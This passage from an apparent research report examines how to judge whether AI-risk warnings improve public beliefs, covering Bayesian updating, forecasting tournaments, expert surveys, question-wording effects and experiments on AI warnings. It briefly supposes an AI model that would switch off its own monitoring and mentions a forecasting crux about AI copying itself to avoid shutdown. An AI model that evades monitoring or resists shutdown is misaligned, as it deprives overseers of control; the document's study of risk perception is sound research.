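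Researchers still disagree about whether the games improve discrimination between true and false claims. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos did improve discrimination, without making people more suspicious in general. But *Mixed news about the Bad News Game* reports four replications in which belief in true tweets fell as much as belief in false ones, or almost as much. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, followed up an Indian study in which discrimination had improved by 0.45. That study had used different headlines before and after the game, so the later set may have been easier. When they swapped the sets for half of their 150 participants, they found no significant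 improvement, though a study of that size could easily miss a small one. Players may also need practice with corrections, since Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found that feedback exercises helped, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*.

The games may therefore teach something, but ratings of fake headlines alone could not have shown whether they do. Studies of AI warnings that measure only belief in true dangers have the same problem, except that the bias is probably towards believing too much.

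Even the measure that Guay and colleagues recommend can change when people's ability to tell true from false has not. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled people who rate headlines from 1 to 7 and are all equally good at telling true from fake. If they spread their ratings over the whole scale, the average true headline scores 1.0 point higher than the average fake one. If they mostly answer 1 or 7, the difference is 2.2 points. A message that makes people answer more emphatically could therefore seem to have taught them something. The difference can also shrink while ability stays the same. If the readers in the quiz above became so credulous that they accepted 95 percent of the true claims, and their *d′* did not change, they would also accept about 87 percent of the false ones. The gap between the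 two rates would shrink from 20 percentage points to 8.

Higham and colleagues prefer a measure called the area under the curve. Researchers treat each point on the rating scale in turn as the border between "true" and "false", and plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. In their model, it barely changed when people used the scale differently.

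No such formula explains why response bias changed. Higham once moved from Canada, where the average student essay got about 70 percent, to Britain, where the average is nearer 62. He lowered his marks without thinking any less of the essays. People who call more AI claims true after a film may likewise have changed only how they answer, or they may find all the claims more plausible. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham show that both changes produce the same hits and false alarms.

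### How far a message should move a reader

Brier scores and quizzes need an answer key. Bayesian reasoning provides a standard that doesn't. It specifies how far people should move from their earlier estimate when they get new evidence. It is simplest in odds, so that a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{chance of this evidence if the danger is real}}{\text{chance of this evidence if it is not}}$$

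Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company's new model would switch off its own monitoring if it could. An outside laboratory picks one safety test at random and publishes the result, whatever it is. Such a test finds trouble in 60 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, in 20 percent of safe ones. If it finds trouble, Ruth should multiply her odds of 1 to 9 by 60/20, or 3, which gives 3 to 9, or a 25 percent chance. If it finds none, she should multiply her odds by 40/80, which lowers her estimate to about 5 percent.

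Before Ruth sees the result, she can't expect the report to raise or lower her estimate on average. By her own estimates, the test has a 24 percent chance of finding trouble and a 76 percent chance of coming back clean. Her average estimate afterwards is 0.24 × 25 plus 0.76 × 5.3, or about 10 percent, which is where she began. If she expected to end up at 15 percent, she would have reason to believe 15 percent now.

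Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the example of a person who sees a 25 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of some reassuring development by 2030. This person would lower their estimate of catastrophe to 6.2 percent if the development happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two estimates average 25 percent.

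The rule applies to what readers expect before they see a message, so a message that raises everyone's estimate need not have misled anyone. They all saw the same test result, and this time it was bad. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks when various forecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In 2023 and 2024 they tended to move their dates earlier, in 2025 later, and in 2026 earlier again. Everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, which could be a sensible response to the same news. Moving in the same direction every year would look worse, because the forecasters should then have anticipated the next move.

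Advocates make the calculation harder because they choose what to show. Suppose a campaign group has the results of ten independent tests like the one above and publicises one bad result. Ruth should consider how likely it was that at least one of the ten would be bad, rather than how likely a single test was to go badly. The chance of at least one bad result is almost 100 percent for a dangerous model and 89 percent for a safe one. The ratio is about 1.12, so her estimate should rise from 10 to 11 percent instead of 25. If the group had only three results to choose from, her estimate should rise to about 18 percent.

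The same discount applies to reassurance. If a company runs ten tests and advertises one clean result, Ruth learns almost nothing, since nearly every dangerous model would pass at least one. She would learn far more from all ten results. If she knew that the campaigners had ten results and could not produce a bad one, that would be strong evidence that the model was safe.

Readers usually have to guess how many results or arguments an advocate looked through. The tests may also share the same faults, in which case ten results contain less information than ten independent ones. Some evidence needs little discounting, whoever presents it, because no amount of searching would find it if AI were safe. Researchers can test whether people adjust for this selection by showing everyone the same incident and telling a random half that an advocate chose it from a hundred. But for most real AI warnings,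 researchers can't calculate how much people's beliefs should change, because experts disagree about how likely the evidence would be if AI were safe.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of the near future can eventually be checked against what happened. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and others were superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

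Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Someone whose expectations rose after reading a 2022 article about rapid AI progress would probably have become more accurate on these questions. However, the participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

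Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

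Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks such as extinction. So a message that improves readers' near-term forecasts has taught them something, but this is little evidence that it has also improved their estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Near-term forecasts do seem connected with beliefs about the speed of progress. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks.

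A single outcome can be a misleading test of a forecaster's judgment. The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has repeatedly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public since the summer of 2025. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the experts gave a 20 percent chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A 20 percent forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.64 if the event happens, even though one in five events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 20 percent do happen. Researchers need dozens of questions, preferably about unrelated events, to tell bad judgment from bad luck.

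### Facts and consistent answers

Questions about established facts are easier to use because researchers can score the answers the same day. They can ask what an AI agent did in a particular incident, or whether a company published its test results. Such questions measure learning well but are a poor test of whether someone's risk estimate is sensible, since two people can know the same facts and draw opposite conclusions. The answers also go out of date. "No AI has reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad" was true in June 2025 but false in August, so researchers have to check their answer key when the survey runs.

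Researchers can also check whether each person's answers are consistent. Ruth can't consistently think that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone by 2050 and a 20 percent chance of doing so by 2100, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. She also can't give extinction from AI a higher chance than extinction from any cause. If such contradictions become more common after a film, its viewers have probably raised their estimates without thinking about what they mean. Researchers can also use the conditional forecasts in the institute's example. They can ask for the chance of a development, then for the chance of catastrophe with and without it, and see whether the weighted average matches the person's overall estimate.

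Checking whether people's answers are consistent reveals some confusion, but it does not show whether their beliefs are accurate. Someone can give consistent answers while putting the risk at 25 percent, 1 percent or one in a million. Some contradictions also come from the way people answer questions about small probabilities, whatever message they have read.

### Panels of experts

If no outcome is available, researchers could compare the public's estimates with those of experts. This worked for radon because experts largely agreed, but for AI the result depends on which experts the researchers consult.

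Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the best-known survey of this group. The median respondent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at about 5 percent, according to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptical camp ended at 0.12 percent and the concerned camp at 20 percent. A message that moves readers from 5 to 10 percent therefore makes them more accurate if the benchmark is the concerned camp's estimate, but less accurate if it is the sceptical camp's or the AI researchers'.

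The collaboration was a careful attempt to find out why such estimates differ. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who thought an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 was very unlikely, and 11 concerned domain experts who thought it was fairly likely. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, argued and searched for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds.

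The two groups barely converged: the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the arguments, since three of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. One of the best cruxes was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap by 2030. The study also appeared in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

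These 22 people can't show how common either view is, because the organisers chose them because they disagreed. The size of the gap also depends on the question. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned group's was 40 percent. Much of the dispute was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

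Large surveys avoid hand-picked camps but have other weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists question wording, who chooses to answer, and anchoring (the pull of a number people have just seen). The median date AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in the 2023 one, and it is unclear how much of that change reflects learning. Repeated surveys can help. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four rounds of the researcher survey between 2016 and 2024, and LEAP goes further by questioning the same people again, so researchers can see who changed their minds and when.

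The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 found more agreement between experts and superforecasters than the debate about extinction would suggest. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. If this panel is the benchmark, a good risk message would make the average American more optimistic. However, the question covers only the most likely direction of AI's effects, so someone who expects AI to be good for the country can still see a 5 percent chance that it kills everyone.

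Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for AGI, with medians of 2050 and 2047. But they were asked when most LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 might give a later date because they think colleagues will take years to admit it. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report after readers noticed a similar confusion, as the comments on its *Introducing LEAP* describe. Panels can also be wrong together. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would manage, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

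With so much disagreement, researchers shouldn't count every step towards a panel's median as learning. They can name the panel and the exact question in advance, and report whether their conclusion about the message changes with a different panel. Some estimates are still less defensible than others. For example, a message that moves readers from 5 percent to 60 percent takes them further from the medians of both camps.

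### Beliefs that no benchmark can score

None of these benchmarks works for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to calculate a Brier score. If humanity reaches 2100, a forecaster who said 20 percent will score 0.04 and one who said 0.12 percent will score almost zero. But both forecasters thought survival was likely, so by Bayes' rule, humanity's survival would shift the odds between them by a factor of only about 1.25 in favour of the lower estimate.

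A benchmark for probabilities also can't show how worried someone should be. Some sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were still concerned about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Researchers who mark such people as overly concerned because their probabilities are low would be judging their values.

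A respondent can also match the benchmark without understanding the risk. Ruth could remember "5 percent" from a headline, repeat it in a survey, and get the same score as someone who had spent 80 hours on the arguments. She might say 20 percent the following week, after seeing a different headline.

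## How question wording changes the risk people report

The number people give in a survey depends on the question as well as on their beliefs. This is a particular problem for questions about the chance that AI causes human extinction, because few people have a figure in mind before being asked.

### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

In connection with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute showed people ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause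 and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave AI extinction a 1 in 50 chance. In the new format, the median respondent considered it a third as likely as a given baby becoming president. The two estimates in the new format were lower than the percentage estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

The follow-up introduced the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so it cannot show which of them lowered the estimates. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about its report, some readers expected the rare examples to matter more. Others blamed the format, since people mostly see "1 in a million" used for lotteries and percentages used for things like elections. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people rare examples with a percentage question and others common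 examples, such as rolling a five, with a "1 in X" question.

It is also unclear which answer is closer to what people believe. According to Avital Morris, who wrote about the institute's research plans, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. That suggests the percentages were too high, but the examples may equally have made the later answers too low.

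Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, doubts that researchers who answer "5 percent" mean something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001 percent but feels they must give a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had had more time to compare the risk with other rare events, yet they gave similar or slightly higher estimates than those who had not. In October 2025, Grace knew of only one study that had found the effect. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, was less sure about such numbers in general. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains," he said in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

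### When 50 percent means "no idea"

People who answer 50 on a probability scale do not always mean 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, in which unusually many people had answered 50. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean that they have no idea. The excess of 50s disappeared when the researchers replaced the open-ended scale with a list of explicit options. De Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, add that people may write 50 to express the phrase "fifty-fifty chance" without intending the number.

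A minority who answer 50 percent because they have no idea can pull the average far from what anyone believes. Suppose 80 of 100 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2 percent, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50. The mean is 11.6 percent. If an article then gives 10 of the 20 enough confidence to join the majority at 2 percent, the mean falls to 6.8 percent, and the article seems to have reassured people who had no estimate to begin with. A confusing article could raise the mean by making people less sure. The median stays at 2 percent in this example, so it is a safer summary, but it would also fail if more than half the sample had no idea.

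Researchers can reduce the problem by explaining the scale. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50 percent means an event is as likely to happen as not, and that 0 percent means it will certainly never happen. A separate "I have no idea" option would let undecided respondents say so instead of giving a number.

### What AI researchers answered to different wordings

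AI researchers are used to numbers, but their answers also vary with the wording. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each respondent randomly received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports how many people answered each version and how many put the chance of this outcome at 10 percent or more.

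| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | At least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high, at 10 percent rather than 5. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median doubled when the share answering 10 percent or more rose by only 4 points, from just under half to just over half. With groups of this size, chance alone can readily produce differences of up to about 5 points in that share, so the rise may mean nothing. The 6-point drop with the 100-year limit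 is harder to put down to chance, and it is consistent with logic, since adding a time limit cannot make extinction more likely.

The survey also asked everyone to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent, lower than the means in the table. If anything, it should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that such AI will exist, and an outcome can be extremely bad without human extinction. Perhaps people gave less to catastrophe because they also had to assign some of the 100 percent to four other outcomes.

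Wording mattered much more for dates. Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would outperform humans at every task by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance in 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50 percent chance in 17. When the question was about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116 instead of 2047.

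By comparison, the extinction answers were fairly stable, with medians of 5 or 10 percent on every version, but they are still easy to misquote. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes many headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Respondents could have been thinking of permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive, and Grace acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the 5 percent referred to literal extinction.

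### Scales with no room for small numbers

Suppose 1,000 people believe a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, but they have to answer on a slider marked in whole percentages. If half choose 0 and half choose 1, the mean is 0.5 percent, which is 50 times the chance they believe is right. Those who choose 0 have also reported that the disaster is impossible, which they don't believe.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was about 15 percent, and the mean was 26 percent. Some of those who answered 1 percent may have meant 1 in 100, while others may have meant "almost certainly not", which could be a probability thousands of times smaller. Coarse answers also lose information, at least from skilled forecasters. Jeffrey Friedman,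 a political scientist, found that precise numbers improved forecasters' accuracy most when the probabilities were very small.

A further problem arises when people choose from ranges, or bins, of different widths. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used seven bins: under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95. They scored each answer at the midpoint of its bin, so everyone in the lowest bin counted as 2.5 percent, including anyone who thought the risk was one in a million. They note that moving to the next bin could mean a change of 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 points in the middle.

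Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of extinction from AI is 0.2 percent and Omar thinks it is 38 percent. After reading the same article, Ruth raises her estimate to 2 percent and Omar raises his to 42 percent. Both know exactly what they believe and answer as accurately as the question allows.

| Question format | Ruth (0.2% to 2%) | Omar (38% to 42%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slider in whole percentages | 0% or 1%, then 2% | 38%, then 42% |
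| Seven bins, scored at the middle | 2.5%, then 2.5% | 30%, then 50% |
| "1 in X" | 1 in 500, then 1 in 50 | 1 in 2.6, then 1 in 2.4 |

Before the article, Ruth's belief appears as 0, 1, 2.5 or 0.2 percent, depending on the question. Her estimate is ten times higher afterwards, but the bins show no change for her and show Omar's 4-point change as 20 points. On the slider, Omar moves at least twice as far as Ruth. In the "1 in X" format, Ruth's change is far larger than Omar's, and his answers are awkward to give.

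Unlike Ruth and Omar, many real respondents have no exact belief to report, so they may look to the scale for hints about which answers are sensible. An undecided person could infer that high estimates are normal because five of the seven bins lie above 20 percent.

### Time limits, conditions and worry

A question without a time limit lets each person choose one. In 2023, YouGov asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a date, and 44 percent answered "very likely" or "somewhat likely". Rethink Priorities suspected that some of them were thinking of the very distant future. In its own poll of 2,444 adults that April, it asked separately about the next 10 years and the next 50. An estimated 9 percent of Americans considered extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. The two polls also used different answer options, so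 the time limit may explain only part of the difference in results. The rise from 9 to 22 percent is clearer evidence of the time limit's effect, because the same people answered both questions.

Unstated conditions cause a similar problem. Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent if nobody intervenes and 2 percent if governments do, and thinks there is a 70 percent chance they will. Without the condition, her answer should be 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2, or 10.4 percent. If she then reads that new laws are coming and raises that 70 percent to 90, her answer should fall to 4.8 percent, even though she still thinks unregulated AI is just as dangerous.

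Questions about concern often mix how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The same YouGov poll asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could have been reporting how likely they thought this was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt, so it asked separately about likelihood and about worry in daily life. An estimated 72 percent worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. The AI Impacts survey has the same weakness as YouGov's question. In that survey, 86 percent of researchers thought that AI-generated false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that this could be because they found it likely, disastrous or both.

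When Rethink Priorities asked about a proposed pause in AI research, it mentioned that some technology leaders supported the idea and others opposed it. Support was 51 percent, compared with 58 to 61 percent in YouGov's versions, one of which mentioned over 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4 percent chose AI, while 42 percent chose nuclear war, a comparison that helps in interpreting the likelihood answers. Because a list also suggests answers, Rethink Priorities (2024) gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces to name likely causes themselves.

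The April poll still relied on phrases such as "moderately likely", which may mean 10 percent to one person and 40 percent to another. Reasonable polls can also produce very different results. In the April poll, an estimated 48 percent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, compared with 9 percent in a Monmouth University poll a few months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, but it also offered fewer answer options and questioned a different sample.

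### Which comparisons survive

If researchers randomly assign people to read a warning or a neutral article and then ask everyone the same question, the wording alone cannot explain a difference between the groups, even if it raises every answer. But the size of the difference can depend on the question. A 6-point effect measured with seven bins may not be 6 points on a slider, and the bins could miss an effect entirely if people's answers shift only within a bin. The warning can also change how people use the scale, for example by making them less likely to write 50 for "no idea" or by mentioning a figure that they then repeat.

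Comparing two groups' risk estimates is much less reliable when the groups answered different questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters in the institute's tournament gave a median chance of 0.38 percent to extinction from AI by 2100. The public's estimate was about five times as high when given as a percentage, at 2 percent, but more than 100,000 times lower than the superforecasters' in the other format, at 1 in 30 million. A comparison across formats could therefore make the public seem far less worried than the superforecasters, even though its percentage estimate was higher. The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares questioned also can't be compared directly with the AI researchers whose question they adapted, because Kestin and Soares added the "unimpeded" condition and replaced free answers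 with bins, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

### Better ways to ask

A good question first defines the event. When Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues surveyed experts about bird flu in 2005, they asked for the probability that the virus would become "an efficient human-to-human transmitter" within three years. They defined this as spreading through at least two generations of human infections, according to *Communicating Uncertainty* in Issues in Science and Technology. Researchers asking about AI could likewise specify whether the event requires everyone to die, by what date it must happen, and whether respondents should assume new regulation.

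In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) report an experiment with 1,202 people. Participants interpreted probabilities more consistently, and distinguished low from high ones better, when they saw numbers rather than words alone. Adding words to the numbers brought no further benefit.

For risks below 1 percent, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies such as 3 in 10,000, because percentages would need decimals. It advises against comparing "1 in X" figures, since readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500. The advice is for people who communicate risks, but survey respondents asked to fill in the X could make the same mistake and give a larger number when they mean a greater risk, a problem that a fixed denominator avoids.

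People may find comparisons even easier. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* reports four experiments in which people made more accurate best guesses when they answered a series of "more or less" questions than when they estimated a quantity directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has suggested trying a version for tiny probabilities, in which people would say whether a risk is higher or lower than, for example, the chance of being struck by lightning. This could suit extinction questions, but the choice of comparisons could raise or lower people's answers, as the ten examples may have done.

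Until someone finds a response format that doesn't influence the answers, researchers can use two. They could randomly assign half of each group to choose from a list of options that increase by factors of ten, from "less than 1 in a million" to "more than 1 in 10", with a separate "I have no idea" option. The other half would give a percentage, with decimals allowed. The two halves will probably report very different levels of risk, but if the warning raises the answers in both, its effect doesn't depend on which of the two formats is used.

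## Experiments on AI warnings and perceived risk

Few studies have randomly assigned people to read warnings about AI, and hardly any of them asked questions with checkable answers. But several asked about more than one belief, and the pattern of changes gives some idea of whether people learned anything. Readers who learned from a message should change their minds mostly about the claims it argued for, whereas general alarm raises perceived risk on every question.

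This test is imperfect because someone who learns that AI is more capable than they thought has reason to expect more harm of several kinds.

### Four essays and a placebo

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, ran an early experiment on his readers in 2016. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he asked each to read one of five essays, chosen by the last digit of their birth date. Four of the essays argued that AI could become dangerous, including a draft of his own. The fifth, the placebo, was about whether the universe is a simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names from the essays. Seventy percent of participants said they had read their essay to the end.

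The main question, chosen beforehand, was "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" The average answer rose by about 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Readers of the four warnings ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, but the warnings did not differ significantly from each other.

Alexander worried that people who had answered the question once would remember their number and give a higher one to please him, so he asked only half of them before the reading. Asking beforehand made no difference to the results, which rules out one kind of demand effect but not all. As a commenter pointed out, readers could easily tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and they may have gone along out of politeness, particularly since many of them liked Alexander.

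He also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10.

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 1 year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
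| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Four of the five answers rose, all by statistically significant amounts. The essays concentrated on different steps. If readers had learned mainly from the arguments they read, each essay should have most affected the steps it argued for, but Alexander found little evidence of that. He suggested that people who became more convinced of AI risk in general may have raised their answers at every step, but he thought the data were too noisy to be sure.

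A commenter who went through the published data found four participants who had given a 10 to human-level AI within a hundred years, to its turning hostile and to its winning, but only a 1 or 2 to their own concern. Another commenter suggested that such people might think capable researchers were already working on the problem.

After a month, Alexander asked everyone again. The effect was about two thirds as large as on the day of the reading, and all four groups were still significantly more concerned than the placebo group. Only 2,347 of the original 3,627 participants came back. If people who had found the warnings annoying or silly were less likely to return, the effect faded more than the follow-up measured. The participants were also unusually familiar with the debate. About 60 percent already knew it fairly well, and only 2 percent had never heard of it.

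### Five headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested much shorter messages on many more people. Critics often say that extinction warnings distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. To test this, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines, as a control, or five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

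Participants then rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various harms. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| Experiment and scale | Existential harms | Immediate harms |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | +0.12 |
| Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | +0.14 |

People who read only about existential threats also rated AI as more capable of immediate harms, and this increase was about half to two thirds as large as the one for existential harms. That looks like a general rise in negative beliefs about AI, plus a smaller effect specific to existential harms. The evidence for the general rise is weaker, though. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so about three would pass the usual significance threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the increase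 for immediate harms was significant only in the first experiment. The increase for existential harms was significant in both experiments on the 5-point scale, but not on the 10-point scale.

The size of the effect also depends on the scale. A rise of 0.25 is 6 percent of the distance from 1 to 5, while a rise of 0.31 is about 3 percent of the distance from 1 to 10, even though the headlines, harms and experiment were the same.

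If existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. In the second experiment, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of 10, a change that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. The third result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least from five headlines.

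Hoes and Gilardi noticed a weakness in the question about capability. A person can think AI is capable of something terrible but be nearly certain it won't happen, and it is unclear from the wording which of the two they are rating. In the later experiments, Hoes and Gilardi therefore also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. Participants considered existential outcomes less likely than immediate harms, but rated their impact about equally. The similar impact ratings are odd, since a catastrophe for all of humanity should rate far higher than biased software. The scale ended at 10, which may have left too little room above the scores people had already given to familiar harms.

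In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks". But the three main questions were about capability, likelihood and impact rather than worry. Someone can think job losses are far more likely than extinction and still worry a great deal about extinction. The comparison between present risks and extinction also has practical importance for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation.

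Hoes and Gilardi also measured belief in conspiracies and in falsehoods unrelated to AI, although their article focuses on the three main questions. These items are a good check for general alarm. If a headline about AI made people more likely to believe a false claim about vaccines, they couldn't have learned that claim from the headline. Conspiracy beliefs are especially suitable because they tend to increase when people feel threatened, according to *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy theories about AI.

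Researchers would have to choose the items carefully. *Suspicious of AI?* divides AI conspiracy theories into those claiming that powerful people secretly use AI for purposes such as tracking citizens and those claiming that AI itself may eventually control humanity. Many AI researchers take the second possibility seriously, and a warning may argue for it openly. Participants who believed it more strongly after such a warning would have accepted its argument, which isn't a sign of paranoia. The theory that 5G radiation caused the COVID-19 pandemic would be a safer choice, because no sensible warning about AI gives people a reason to believe it.

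### Longer articles

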